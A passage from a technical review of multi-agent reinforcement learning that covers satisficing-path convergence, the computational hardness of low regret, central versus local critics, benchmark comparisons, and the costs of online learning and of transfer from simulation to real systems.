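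The paper uses satisficing paths to explain how agents get there. On such a path, any agent that satisfies the inequality above keeps its policy, while the others may switch to any policy, even a worse one. This lets them leave cycles that they couldn't escape by playing best replies.

Matching pennies has such a cycle. Player 1 wins when the two choices match. Suppose both players choose heads, so player 1 is content and player 2 is not. Player 2's best reply is to always play tails, but it may instead try playing tails 70% of the time, in which case it is still not content. Player 1 now loses 70% of the time, so it isn't content either. Both may therefore change policy in the same round, and if both happen to switch to playing heads and tails with equal probability, they reach the equilibrium.

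The algorithm follows this idea using learned values. At the end of each phase, a content agent keeps its policy, and any other agent has a fixed chance of picking a random policy from a long but finite list. Yongacoglu and colleagues proved that when agents see the counts for each local state, a fine enough list and long enough phases make the probability of being at a subjective ε-equilibrium as close to 1 as desired in every sufficiently late phase. A similar result holds when agents see the full state.

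When agents see only a rough summary of the counts, or only their own local state, nobody has proved that a subjective equilibrium always exists, and the convergence result for these cases assumes that one does. The existence proof for richer observations doesn't apply here because an agent with so little information no longer faces an MDP. A very large population may help, since the mean field then changes little from step to step. But if a game had no subjective equilibrium among the available policies, at least one agent would always be dissatisfied, and the search would never end.

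The health simulation with 20 agents tested one of these unproved cases, because its agents saw only a rough summary of the population's health. The share of the 250 trials in which all 20 agents were content rose from 0% at the start to 58% by phase 5, 74% by phase 10 and 84% by phase 19. On average, 19.75 agents were content in the later phases. Many of these agents weren't following the policy the researchers had considered most sensible, and agents in the same trial often settled on different policies.

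This is fast for a random search, since each agent had about 2 × 10²² policies to choose from, but 20 phases of 25,000 steps still come to 500,000 steps, or nearly 1,400 years if each step is a day. The search was this fast because agents accept a wide range of policies. With ε at 5, an agent was satisfied even if it believed it was losing a fifth of the value of operating normally forever. Finding the team optimum is harder, because there may be only one acceptable combination of policies.

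### Why low regret is hard to guarantee

Agents with partly conflicting interests may have no team optimum, so researchers often aim for low regret instead. This is easy in games with one state, where standard algorithms make an agent's average regret shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√*T* as the number of rounds *T* grows, whatever the other agents do.

Stochastic games are harder because the fixed policy used for comparison can react to what happens during an episode. Suppose the controllers play the A/B game in episodes of ten steps, and controller 2 plays only A in half of the episodes and only B in the other half. If controller 1 always plays A, it earns an average of 5 per step, and no policy that ignores the events of the episode does better. A policy that starts with A and switches to B for the rest of the episode if the first step earns nothing would earn 100 in half of the episodes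 and 54 in the others, an average of 7.7 per step. Controller 1 therefore has no regret compared with Markovian policies, which look only at the current state, but a regret of 2.7 per step compared with policies that use the episode's history.

*Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) proved that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm can in general achieve low regret in stochastic games, even when all the agents run the same algorithm independently. Earlier work had shown that low regret is intractable against arbitrary opponents, but researchers had hoped that it might be achievable when all the agents used the same algorithm.

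Their proof uses the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no agent would gain by committing in advance to one fixed policy. Let *P* be a probability distribution over joint policies, from which a random draw selects the policies for each episode. It is an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium if

$$\max_{\pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i', P_{-i}) - V_i(P) \leq \epsilon \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

where *V*ᵢ(*P*) is agent *i*'s expected reward when everyone follows the draw, and *V*ᵢ(πᵢ′, *P*₋ᵢ) is its expected reward if it always plays πᵢ′ while the others follow the draw.

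When agents learn for *T* episodes, an equal mixture of their *T* joint policies is an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium if and only if each agent's average regret is at most ε. Because the agents learn separately, each joint policy is a product policy, in which they make their random choices independently. Independent learners with low regret would therefore produce a sparse equilibrium, meaning a mixture of relatively few product policies.

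Foster and colleagues showed that finding such a mixture is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. They turn any two-player game with one state into a stochastic game of similar size, and any sparse equilibrium of the stochastic game can be converted efficiently into an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original. Sparseness matters because it leaves only a short list of policies the others could be following, so an agent can work out which one it is from the early steps of an episode, as controller 1 did in the example. If an agent can't gain even by doing this, the others must already be playing close to a Nash equilibrium for much of the episode.

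Computing a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution. Researchers widely believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can find an equilibrium in every game.

| Game | Assumption | What the theorem rules out |
|---|---|---|
| **Two agents with Markovian policies, known game** | PPAD contains problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve | A polynomial-time algorithm that gives every agent low regret |
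| **Three agents with any policies, known game** | The same, even for algorithms that use randomness | A polynomial-time algorithm that gives every agent low regret |
| ***m* agents, unknown game** | None | Any algorithm that gives every agent low regret without a number of trial episodes that grows exponentially with *m* |

The first two rows, but not the third, assume that Nash equilibria can't be computed in polynomial time. The third row is no obstacle when there are only a few agents, because an algorithm can estimate every reward and transition probability. All three are worst-case results, so independent learners may still have low regret in many games. Every agent sees the full state, so this difficulty, unlike the hardness of Dec-POMDPs, doesn't come from private information.

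### Central computation faces the same limit

The theorem's lower bounds also apply to a central computer that knows the whole game and chooses every agent's policy, if it must produce a sequence of product policies with low regret for every agent. Pooling data doesn't make such a sequence easier to produce, so the theorem is not an argument for CTDE.

A team that sees the full state is an important exception, because a central planner that knows the game can solve it as an MDP, and agents that repeat the team optimum in every episode have no regret. The theorem therefore matters most when agents' interests partly conflict.

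An efficient algorithm can compute a coarse correlated equilibrium in any stochastic game if the mixture doesn't have to be sparse, but the agents need a common source of random numbers to carry it out. Suppose the two controllers want to match on A half the time and on B the other half. They earn an average of 8 if they follow the same coin toss, but only 4 if each tosses its own coin, because they then mismatch half the time.

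V-learning, which several groups developed around 2021, uses common random numbers in this way. The agents run a simple learning algorithm independently for *T* episodes and use shared random bits only afterwards, to extract a coarse correlated equilibrium from what they have learned. This equilibrium withstands deviations to policies that use the agent's history. Before the hardness theorem, it was unclear whether the policies played during learning might themselves have low regret. Foster and colleagues showed that, if the PPAD assumption holds, these policies can't have low regret in general, because V-learning is efficient and its agents use independent Markovian policies while they learn.

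Agents can also avoid the lower bound by aiming for a weaker form of regret. Foster and colleagues cite a 2022 algorithm that gives every agent low regret compared with fixed Markovian policies. This form of regret wouldn't count the 2.7 per step that controller 1 could gain by reacting to its partner. Etesami's regret bound is also compatible with the theorem, because it compares agents only with policies that use their current local state, and covers only games where each agent controls its own local state.

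Shared random numbers are much easier to provide than shared data. If the three companies with signals on one road could all see the road's full state, they could run V-learning separately and then follow random numbers published by the road authority, without revealing their software or records. But they could play the equilibrium only after they finished learning, and the method wouldn't limit each company's losses before then.

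## Whether pooled information produces better policies

Shared data would still be worth collecting if it led to better policies. Under both CTDE and separate learning, each agent acts on its own observations during execution, so any advantage must come from training.

### Joint and separate gradients

Pooling makes no difference for REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, if all agents update together after the same episodes. As shown earlier, each agent's update from its own data then equals its part of the team's update. Amato traces this result to a 2000 paper by Leonid Peshkin and colleagues.

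In the A/B game, if controller 1 plays A with probability *p* and controller 2 plays A with probability *q*, their average reward is

$$J = 10pq + 6(1-p)(1-q)$$

and its slope with respect to *p* is 16*q* − 6. When controller 2 plays B 80% of the time, *q* is 0.2 and the slope is −2.8, so controller 1 should play A less often. A central computer that has the whole payoff table and both policies calculates the same slope, and it also moves the controllers towards B.

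A single controller that chose pairs of actions could shift probability directly from both playing B to both playing A, which increases the reward by 4 each time. Two separate policies can't make that shift in small steps, because from this starting point each small step towards A loses more reward through mismatches than it gains. Calculating the gradients centrally doesn't remove this obstacle, because the policies still act separately.

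### Central and local critics

*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) proved that centralised and decentralised critics give the same policy update on average. The paper examined whether a central critic's extra information helps agents cooperate and makes training more stable, as many researchers had assumed.

Once both critics have learned, the local critic's value for agent *i*'s action is the average of the central critic's values over everything that agent *i* can't see:

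$$Q_i(h_i,a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \mid h_i,a_i\,\big]$$

The policy update multiplies the critic's value by ∇log πᵢ(*a*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ), which depends only on agent *i*'s own history and action. The expected update is therefore the same whether the critic averages over the other agents before this multiplication or the averaging happens afterwards, across many samples.

The theorem requires both critics to have fully converged for the current policies. Lyu and colleagues call this unrealistic, since the policies keep changing while the critics learn. The proof also limits histories to a fixed length, so that their long-run frequencies settle, and assumes the agents have the same form of policy in both versions. Both critics must use histories rather than the hidden state.

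The two updates have the same average but not the same variance. Suppose again that controller 2 plays B 80% of the time. Whenever controller 1 plays A, a local critic values that action at 2. A central critic values it at 10 if controller 2 also played A and at 0 if it didn't. These values also average 2, but their variance is

$$0.2\,(10-2)^2 + 0.8\,(0-2)^2 = 16$$

which means that a typical value is 4 away from the average.

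Suppose controller 1's policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of playing A. The average update to this parameter is proportional to −0.45 with either critic, but the variance is about 3.3 with the central critic and 1.0 with the local one. The central critic therefore needs about three times as many samples for an equally precise estimate. COMA subtracts a baseline partly to reduce this variance, but in this example the baseline would raise it to about 3.9.

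Lyu and colleagues proved that, under the same assumptions, a central critic never gives lower variance than a local one. The other agents' observations add noise, as do their actions. In one thought experiment, an agent earns *r* if its action matches a random binary signal that only its partner sees, and −*r* otherwise. A local critic values every action at 0, which is the correct average. A central critic also receives the partner's signal, so its value is *r* half the time and −*r* the other half, with a variance of *r*². The agent can't use this information because it never sees the signal.

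### Why a central critic can be more accurate

A local critic averages over the other agents' behaviour during learning, so its estimates go out of date when that behaviour changes. If controller 2 stops favouring B and chooses at random, the average value of A rises from 2 to 5. With a learning rate of 0.1, a local critic's estimate would still be below 4 after controller 1 had tried A ten more times. A central critic would need no correction, because matching on A still earns 10 and a mismatch still earns nothing.

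In longer tasks, the central critic's values also become outdated, because they include future rewards that depend on every agent's policy. But its targets are less noisy, so its estimates are usually easier to correct. The trade-off is therefore between a more accurate critic and a steadier policy update, and Lyu and colleagues don't expect either to be better in general. They do expect local critics to scale better to large teams, because a central critic's input grows with every agent.

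Their experiments included the Climb Game, in which two agents each choose from three actions.

| | Agent 1: first action | Agent 1: second action | Agent 1: third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2: first action** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 2: second action** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 2: third action** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Against a partner that chooses at random, agent 1's first action is worth −6.3 on average and its third is worth 3.7. In 50 runs of each method, agents with local critics and agents with a central critic both settled on the third action and earned 5. A single controller for both agents always found the reward of 11. The two critic methods hadn't reached an equilibrium, since agent 2 could have raised the reward to 6 by switching to its second action, so longer training might have improved their reward a little.

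The other tests, mostly with 20 runs per method, had similar results. When two agents could push a box to a nearby target for a reward of 10 or to a distant one for 100, they chose the nearby target under both methods. The two methods also performed similarly in several other tasks, including StarCraft battles. The central critic did worse in some navigation tasks and in a task where agents had to catch a moving target at the same moment. Its disadvantage in the catching task grew as the grid expanded from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12, which increased the range of possible observations.

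The clearest difference came in a two-agent version of the tiger problem, where the agents earn 20 if they open the correct door together and lose 100 if they open different doors. Agents trained with a central critic learned to open an agreed door immediately, without listening for the tiger, and did worse than agents trained with local critics. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the central critic's noisier updates, which shifted the policies so much that the agents rarely managed to listen and then open the same door at the same time, and so learned not to attempt it.

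### Critics that take in the hidden state

As the tiger example showed earlier, a critic that takes in only the true state also discourages listening. Many algorithms judge an action by

$$r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Listening doesn't move the tiger, so *s′* and *s* are the same state and, without discounting, their values cancel. If the reward for listening is −1, the critic's score for it is always −1, whatever the agents hear.

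Suppose one agent earns 10 for opening the safe door and loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger behind it, and each sound correctly indicates the tiger's position 85% of the time. Opening the right-hand door is worth −6.5 on average after one sound from the left, and 6.7 after two. A critic can attribute this improvement to the second sound only if its input includes the agent's history.

According to Amato, such critics can be arbitrarily wrong, although they can work well where agents see nearly everything. He counts StarCraft among these cases, but even there, the state isn't always the best input. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* introduced MA-Trace, an actor-critic method that corrects for slightly outdated data from many parallel simulators. Its critic usually did about as well with the agents' combined observations as with the full state, but in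 two of the hardest battles, the full-state version learned much more slowly and often failed. Giving the critic both inputs had no clear advantage over using the observations alone.

These critics used current observations rather than whole histories, so the experiment doesn't isolate the problem in the tiger example. But it does complicate comparisons between a central critic that takes in the state and a local critic that takes in a history, because a difference in their results may come from the type of input rather than from pooling.

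### StarCraft and other early benchmarks

The MA-Trace paper lists median win rates for several older algorithms in 14 StarCraft battles, following earlier benchmark papers. The averages below give each battle equal weight.

| Algorithm | Values used in training | Average win rate | 27 marines against 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MAPPO** | Central critic | 96% | 94% |
| **Independent PPO** | Local critic | 93% | 69% |
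| **QMIX** | Monotonic joint value | 81% | 39% |
| **Independent Q-learning** | Separate Q-values | 31% | 0% |
| **COMA** | Central critic | 18% | 0% |

MAPPO matched or beat independent PPO in every battle, with an average lead of about three percentage points, but more than half of its total lead came from the battle of 27 marines against 30. Without that battle, the average lead is 1.4 points. Independent PPO beat QMIX in ten battles, tied in three and lost one. COMA, which has a central critic, did worse on average than independent Q-learning. In these tests, the choice of algorithm mattered far more than whether the critic was central.

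Experiments with MA-Trace provide stronger evidence for central critics. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compared it with a version in which each agent had its own critic, trained on that agent's observations. This version learned much more slowly and failed to reach good performance. Independent PPO may have performed only slightly worse than MAPPO because its standard implementations share networks between agents.

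Sharing a network among agents also helped MA-Trace's policies. When each agent had a separate network, training was faster in some easy battles but failed completely in the hardest. Pooling experience in a shared network may therefore have helped more than giving the critic more input.

Lee and colleagues found that the value of a central critic depended on the game. In the two-player version of Space Invaders, MAPPO did better than the independent learners, perhaps because the critic could connect the shared reward to both players' actions. In Pong, where both players see everything, independent deep Q-learning won more than half of its games against the other methods, while MAPPO and MADDPG did not. The researchers trained each algorithm only five times. They also kept the default settings, so some algorithms might have improved with tuning.

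### Maintaining a system with spare parts

These benchmarks rank algorithms but don't measure how far each one falls short of the best possible result. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* makes that measurement for four agents that each maintain one component of a system. A component can be undamaged, badly damaged or failed. At each step, its agent can leave it alone, inspect it or repair it.

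The researchers varied how many of the four components had to work for the system to run, from one in a parallel system to all four in a series system. As a benchmark, they used a near-optimal policy computed by a planner with a complete model and every inspection result. They then trained nine algorithms ten times each. Two used a single controller for all four components, and in the other seven the agents chose their actions separately.

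The best policies from the seven multi-agent methods cost an average of 0.3% more than the benchmark in the series system and 10.3% more in the parallel system. The best single method in the parallel system, which had a central critic, cost 6.3% more. Agents in a series system can do well by looking after their own components, because every component matters. In a parallel system, the cheapest plan is to keep some components working and let the others fail, so the agents need to divide the work.

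Under the best method, two of the four agents each repaired their component every five steps, with the second agent three steps behind the first, while the other two did nothing. None of the agents could observe the time or the other components, but they had learned a schedule during joint training that each could follow on its own.

Adding up individual values works badly here. Suppose two components have failed, a system failure costs 100 and the repairs cost 10 and 20. Either repair prevents system failure, so agent 1 should make the cheaper one alone. If the training data contain all four combinations of actions equally often, an additive method credits each repair with avoiding half of the failure cost, or 50. Both agents therefore repair, at a total cost of 30. The study proves this for additive methods in general, but the proof depends on equally frequent combinations. If agent 1 already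 repairs 95% of the time, the average total cost is 29.5 when agent 2 repairs and 14.5 when it does nothing, so the additive method correctly leaves agent 2 idle.

The study includes the result of every run, so readers can compare typical runs as well as the best ones. The table shows the extra cost in the parallel system.

| Method | Information in training | Information when acting | Best run | Median run |
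|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single deep Q-learner** | All components | All components | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| **DCMAC** | All components | All components | 6.8% | 7.0% |
| **Actor-critic, central critic** | All components | Own component | 6.3% | 10.1% |
| **MAPPO** | All components | Own component | 7.4% | 12.6% |
| **QMIX** | All components | Own component | 12.5% | 19.6% |
| **VDN** | All components | Own component | 15.4% | 20.4% |
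| **Independent PPO** | Own component | Own component | 8.6% | 10.9% |
| **Actor-critic, local critic** | Own component | Own component | 14.9% | 30.8% |

The average loss of 10.3% combines the effect of acting separately with the errors each algorithm made while learning. It does not measure the effect of decentralised training, because most of the methods behind it used every agent's information in training, and DCMAC's agents also had it when they acted.

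One policy in the table used only local information and lost 6.3%, so acting on local information can't by itself force a larger loss, and the unavoidable loss may be much smaller. DCMAC's agents each had all the information needed to carry out their part of the benchmark policy, yet their best run still lost 6.8%, so that loss must come from learning. The benchmark isn't exact, because the planner ran for 48 hours without proving that its policy was optimal. If a better policy exists, all these losses are larger.

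MAPPO and independent PPO differ mainly in their critics, so we can compare them to estimate the effect of decentralised training. MAPPO lost 1.2 percentage points less than independent PPO in their best runs, but 1.7 points more in the median run. Its results also varied more from run to run. Lyu and colleagues' analysis would lead us to expect this, but ten runs are too few to establish that the effect they analysed is the cause.

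The other pair of actor-critic methods shows a large benefit from a central critic, 8.6 points in the best run and more than 20 in the median run. With local critics, two of the ten runs ended with costs more than four times the benchmark. Both methods in this pair reuse old experience from a replay buffer, whereas the two PPO methods learn only from recent data. Old experience is especially harmful to a local critic because it reflects partners that have since changed. But the PPO methods also trained for 20 million steps instead of 2.5 million, so recent data may not be the only reason for their smaller gap.

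### Learning joint values and acting on them

A central learner can choose poorly even when its values are correct. Suppose two agents in the Climb Game each have a perfect copy of the payoff table. If each rates its actions by their average payoff across all of its partner's actions, both choose the third action and earn 5. They earn 11 if each instead plays its part of the highest entry in the table, which is the first action for both.

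*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) compares independent and central Q-learning in a chase between two predators and two prey. The chase took place on grids of 5 × 5 and 8 × 8 squares, with three combinations of speed and either limited or unlimited stamina. Independent Q-learners kept a separate table for each agent. The central Q-learner kept one table per team, covering all 25 joint actions, and learned from the team's total reward. Each method trained for 200,000 episodes with ten random seeds.

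When the central learner's agents averaged over their partners' actions, they did worse than independent learners as both predators and prey. Predators took up to 18.2 steps longer to make two captures, and prey were caught up to 24.4 steps sooner. The differences were statistically significant in 22 of 24 comparisons on the small grid and in all 24 on the large one.

Acting on the best joint action helped a great deal in only one setting, the small grid with faster prey and unlimited stamina, where it cut the average capture time from 40.8 steps to 23.7. In the other small-grid settings it helped little or not at all, and in one of them it made captures 5.7 steps slower. On the large grid, it made captures 6% to 15% slower in every setting.

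A likely reason is that the large grid has far more situations to learn about, and choosing the best entry in a joint table is useful only if the team has enough experience to fill the table in. All values started at zero and most rewards were negative, so actions the team had never tried looked better than familiar ones. The predators had never tried the highest-valued joint action in 80% to 94% of the situations they encountered on the large grid, compared with 14% to 27% on the small grid.

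The comparison also depended on how each method broke ties between actions, a minor programming choice. In the usual code, independent learners take the first listed action, while the central learner chooses at random. Under these rules, independent learning led to faster captures in five of six settings on the large grid. When both methods broke ties at random, central learning was faster in five of six. Most of the agents' moves on that grid were choices among untried actions, so the tie-breaking rule often determined what they did. Agents that tended to move in the same direction could also appear to be coordinating.

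These results don't show that central learning is generally worse. A single predator could capture prey, so the task didn't require teamwork, and Atif and colleagues didn't tune the settings for each method. Their central learner also differs from most CTDE methods, which train separate policies or individual values. As in the earlier comparison of networked and centralised agents, the outcome depends partly on the central learner's design.

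### What these tests count as decentralised

Nearly all the "decentralised" methods in these comparisons were trained in simulators that researchers could restart. Many also pooled data through shared networks. In the maintenance study, every method with separate policies shared parameters, including the two listed as training each agent only on information from its own component. Lee and colleagues also used parameter sharing for their independent learners in the Space Invaders and Pong tests.

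Such experiments mainly compare different critics or ways of combining values. If both methods already share a network, the results may understate the benefit of pooling. The predator-prey study avoids this problem because its independent learners kept separate tables, but they still played 200,000 episodes, each from a fresh start. None of these experiments tests how separate learners would perform if they had to control a working system while they learned.

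Simulated learners also benefit from having the best result chosen after training. The maintenance study tested 11 versions of each policy from every training run, using 100,000 simulated trials per version, and kept the best. The best-run figures are from the best of ten separate runs. The operators of a real bridge or power station can't repeat its history ten times. If each maintenance step took a month, even one of the shorter training runs would last more than 200,000 years.

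## The cost of learning during operation and the cost of not learning

A simulated team can play 200,000 episodes badly without harming anyone, but an online learner's mistakes affect whoever is using the system. Training in advance avoids those mistakes, but the resulting policy may not suit the real system, and if it no longer learns, the mismatch remains until someone retrains it.

### The price of an experiment

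In the A/B game, matching on A earns 10, matching on B earns 6 and a mismatch earns nothing. Suppose two online learners have found the best pair, but each still acts at random 10% of the time. Half of these random choices are A anyway, so each controller plays A on 95% of steps. Their average reward is

$$0.95^2 \times 10 + 0.05^2 \times 6 = 9.04$$

so exploration costs them 0.96 per step for as long as they keep learning.

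The cost rises with the number of agents. If *n* agents must all choose A and each explores on a fraction ρ of steps, they succeed with probability

$$\Big(1-\frac{\rho}{2}\Big)^n$$

Twenty agents that explore 10% of the time succeed only about 36% of the time. To succeed 90% of the time, they would have to explore only about 1% of the time. Each agent would then try B once in 190 steps, or about every five hours if a step is a 90-second signal cycle. Fifty tries would take ten days.

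Etesami's regret bound limits an agent's average loss over a long run, but it doesn't limit the harm on any single day.

### Learning without resets

A mismatch in the A/B game loses one step's reward, but the effects of a mistake at a traffic signal can last longer. Suppose one approach to a junction can clear 1,000 cars an hour, or 25 per cycle, and 950 arrive each hour. If the signal gives this approach no green light for one cycle as an experiment, 25 extra cars have to wait. The spare capacity is 50 cars an hour, so the queue takes half an hour to clear. At night, with 500 cars arriving each hour, it would clear in three minutes.

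If the signal acts at random on 10% of cycles and half of those choices are this bad, the approach loses 5% of its capacity, which is all it had to spare, so the queue may keep growing. Without resets, the learner also collects its next records on a congested road. Similarly, a bad update in Benjamin and Abate's non-episodic runs affects where the agents start the next round.

Rare situations are a separate problem. If a situation arises for one cycle a month, an agent that tries an alternative action 5% of the time needs 1,000 months, or 83 years, to try it 50 times. Trying both actions equally often would cut this to just over eight years, but the agent would then experiment heavily in the situations it understands least.

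Some mistakes can also damage equipment. *MARLEM* warns that if many households discharge their batteries at once when prices peak, they can overload power lines. Each household's discharge might be harmless by itself, so an agent can't judge the danger from its own battery.

### When the simulator is wrong

Training adapts a policy to the simulator, including its errors. With several agents, a small error can grow because when one agent moves slightly differently than it did in simulation, the others respond differently too.

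Jain, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JaxRobotarium*, compared how trained teams performed in simulation and on a public testbed of small wheeled robots. They trained the teams in simulation with four algorithms on eight tasks, then ran the best policy for each combination of algorithm and task five times on the real robots, 160 runs in total. Many combinations performed about as well as in simulation. The largest differences from simulation came in two tasks, including one where the robots had to chase and tag a more agile prey.

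| Method | Average tags in simulation | Average tags on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| **PQN, a Q-learning method without a replay buffer** | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| **QMIX** | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| **MAPPO** | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| **Independent PPO** | 5.2 | 3.8 |

With only five runs per figure, the standard errors are as high as 1.7 tags, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. But QMIX ranked last in simulation and almost first on real robots, so the simulator was a poor guide to which method to install. Jain and colleagues found that small changes in the robots' positions could make the prey behave quite differently, and the real and simulated chases then diverged. They conclude that a simulator can be accurate for single robots but inaccurate for a team.

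A common remedy is to vary the simulator during training so that the policy doesn't depend on the simulator's exact details. Jain and colleagues added random noise to the robots' actions and tested the policies from three starting positions. PQN's average on real robots rose from 1.6 tags to 4.7. The gap between QMIX's real and simulated results also narrowed, but partly because its average on real robots fell from 2.6 to 1.8.

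Real traffic differs from simulated traffic too. A policy trained in simulation controls 67 electronic speed-limit signs on Interstate 24 near Nashville. In *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared observations from ten real days and ten simulations. The simulations closely resembled one another, the real days varied more, and the real and simulated data differed most. The real sensors also reported every 30 seconds, although training had assumed one report a minute.

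The researchers call the policy robust because safety rules rarely had to correct it. This shows that the rules allowed most of its choices, but not that those choices were as good as in simulation.

### When the system changes

A policy that works well on the first day can stop working later. Suppose a contractor replaces controller 2 with a device that always plays B. If controller 1 has a fixed policy, it keeps playing A and earns nothing. If controller 1 is instead an independent Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1, its value for A falls from 9.5 to below its value for B (about 0.3) within 33 failures. It then plays B except when it explores, and earns an average of 5.7.

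However, learners don't adapt to every change. Suppose instead that both controllers remain, but roadworks cut the reward for matching on A from 10 to 3. They should now match on B and earn 6. But each controller's partner still plays A 95% of the time, so playing A earns 2.85 on average and playing B only 0.3. Neither learner switches, and exploration leaves them slightly worse off than two fixed controllers.

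| Situation | Fixed policies | Learners with 10% exploration | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing changes** | 10 | 9.04 | 10 |
| **New partner always plays B** | 0 | 5.7 after adapting | 6 |
| **Matching on A falls to 3** | 3 | 2.72 | 6 |

A learner can correct a problem if changing its own action is enough, but not if two agents must change their actions together.

Whether live learning gains more reward than it loses also depends on how quickly engineers can correct a fixed policy. Suppose that once a year a partner switches to always playing B. With 10% exploration, the learner needs about two months of better rewards after the switch to make up for a year of exploration. Learning is therefore better only if engineers would take longer than that to notice the problem and install a new policy. With 1% exploration, the threshold falls to about six days.

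Less exploration is enough in this example because controller 1 can detect that A has stopped working by playing it. If B improved while A still worked, controller 1 would need to explore to discover the improvement.

### Unfamiliar partners

Joint training can produce conventions that outsiders don't share. Suppose two controllers earn 10 if they both choose A or both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Two separately trained teams could each earn 10, but if one settled on A and the other on B, a mixed pair with one controller from each team would always earn 0. If each team is equally likely to settle on A or B, a mixed pair earns 5 on average.

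One remedy is to include unfamiliar partners in training. McAlinden, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, study a changing group of learners that must work with teammates outside their control. They proved that a critic given those teammates' histories can produce less variable estimates than one given only the learners' histories, and both kinds of estimate are correct on average. The extra histories can help because a poor result may simply mean that the learners drew weak partners, which the critic can then take into account.

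Lyu and colleagues proved that central critics never reduce variance when updates multiply by the critic's value directly. McAlinden and colleagues instead study advantage estimates, which compare a result with a prediction, so better predictions can remove noise. Once deployed, the learners must recognise a new partner from their own observations, and may fail if it behaves unlike any they met in training.

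Engineers can also look for coordination failures before installing a fixed policy. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) compares the agents' highest Q-values at the start of an episode. These values estimate future reward, so they should be similar for agents that share a reward. If one agent's highest value is 10 and the other's is 6, the agents are probably trying to coordinate on different actions. This method found more failures than random or genetic search in most of the configurations tested across four simulated environments.

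The check needs only one calculation per agent, so engineers can screen many starting positions with little computation. But it would miss a mismatch if both ways of matching gave a reward of 10, because the agents' expectations would agree. It also can't detect disagreements that develop later in the episode.

### Training together, then adapting separately

One compromise is to train agents together in a simulator and let each one continue learning after deployment. They would begin with useful policies and could then correct for some of the simulator's errors. But the central critic needs information from every agent, so each agent would have to switch to a local critic after deployment.

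A new local critic starts with inaccurate predictions. Suppose the delay in the A/B game is 10 minutes if both controllers play A, 14 if both play B and 20 if they differ, and each controller plays A 95% of the time. If controller 1's critic initially predicts no delay, its policy updates have the same average as with an accurate critic but more than five times the variance. A few unlucky updates could undo much of the earlier training.

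Engineers could use the simulator to train a local critic for each agent, alongside the central one. The agents would then start with more useful predictions, although errors in the simulator would affect those predictions too.

Even with a good local critic, problems can arise when all agents begin exploring at once. Suppose each of twenty agents can choose A, which gives it a reward of 10 if everyone chooses A and nothing otherwise, or a safe action that always gives it 5. Central training teaches them all to choose A. If they then start learning separately, each choosing at random 10% of the time, the other nineteen agents all choose A only 38% of the time. The expected reward for A falls to 3.8, so the agents learn to prefer the safe action, and A's expected reward falls further as they switch.

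In this example, A remains better if the exploration rate is below about 7%. The agents could also explore one at a time, but someone would have to arrange the turns. Bolliger and colleagues likewise warn that agents trained independently may develop incompatible policies, even when each learns a model of what the others will do.

Experiments have tested parts of this combination. *MA-FPPO* (2026) first trains policies on stored data and then improves them through new interaction. The second stage greatly improved policies trained on poor data. Using a central critic in this stage improved results in all four settings tested, although the agents' policies were decentralised with or without it. Agents that adapt without a central critic might therefore lose some of the benefit. In one comparison, the second stage lasted 50 million steps, which would take nearly 143 years at one 90-second signal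 cycle per step.

*TANDEM* (2026) describes other methods that gradually withdraw central information during training until the policy can act without it. This prepares agents to act alone but doesn't show that they can all keep learning alone.

There is stronger evidence that a single robot can learn in a simulator and then keep learning in the real world. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 real training runs on three types of robot. Some widely used default settings were harmful, but with a suitable set of standard methods the robots learned reliably across tasks and machines. These robots didn't have to adapt to other learners, so the results don't show how well robots learn when all of them are exploring at once.

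### Robots that learned while operating

Several robots can learn in the real world if they pool their data. *USER* (2026) describes four robot arms at two sites 3 km apart that learned to insert a peg. All four reached a 100% success rate within about 43 minutes. They trained through one shared system, so the learning was live but not decentralised. Arms at different sites couldn't interfere with each other.

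Oliveri, van Laake and colleagues (2021) came much closer to online decentralised learning in *Continuous learning of emergent behavior in robotic matter*. They built a robot from a chain of modules, each with a pump, a soft actuator that expands and contracts, and a motion sensor. A module can't move by itself, but the chain moves if the modules pump at suitable times. Each module makes a small random change to its timing, measures its own speed over two pumping cycles, and keeps or rejects the change based on that speed. The modules exchange no messages and affect one another only by pushing and pulling.

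In one run, a robot with two active modules reached its top speed of about 4.5 mm per cycle after 80 seconds. With three active modules, robots using the original algorithm improved at first but later slowed down. Each module stored the speed it had measured when it last accepted a change. If noise or an easy stretch of track had made that speed unusually high, the module later rejected useful changes. Distributed Q-learning has a similar weakness, since it never lowers its estimates.

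The researchers changed the algorithm so that each module always stored its latest speed, even when it rejected a change. Robots with three active modules then reached about 4 mm per cycle. After the researchers disabled one module's actuator, the remaining modules found a new way to move, whereas the original algorithm got stuck.

Robots with seven active modules averaged only about 2.5 mm per cycle. They sometimes reached 4 mm but couldn't maintain it, which Oliveri and colleagues attribute to each module's continuing random changes. In simulations, the average speed fell towards 1.7 mm as the number of modules rose to 20. Smaller changes increased the final speed but slowed learning. The lower speed with more modules fits the calculation for twenty agents in the A/B game, where constant exploration did more harm as the team grew.

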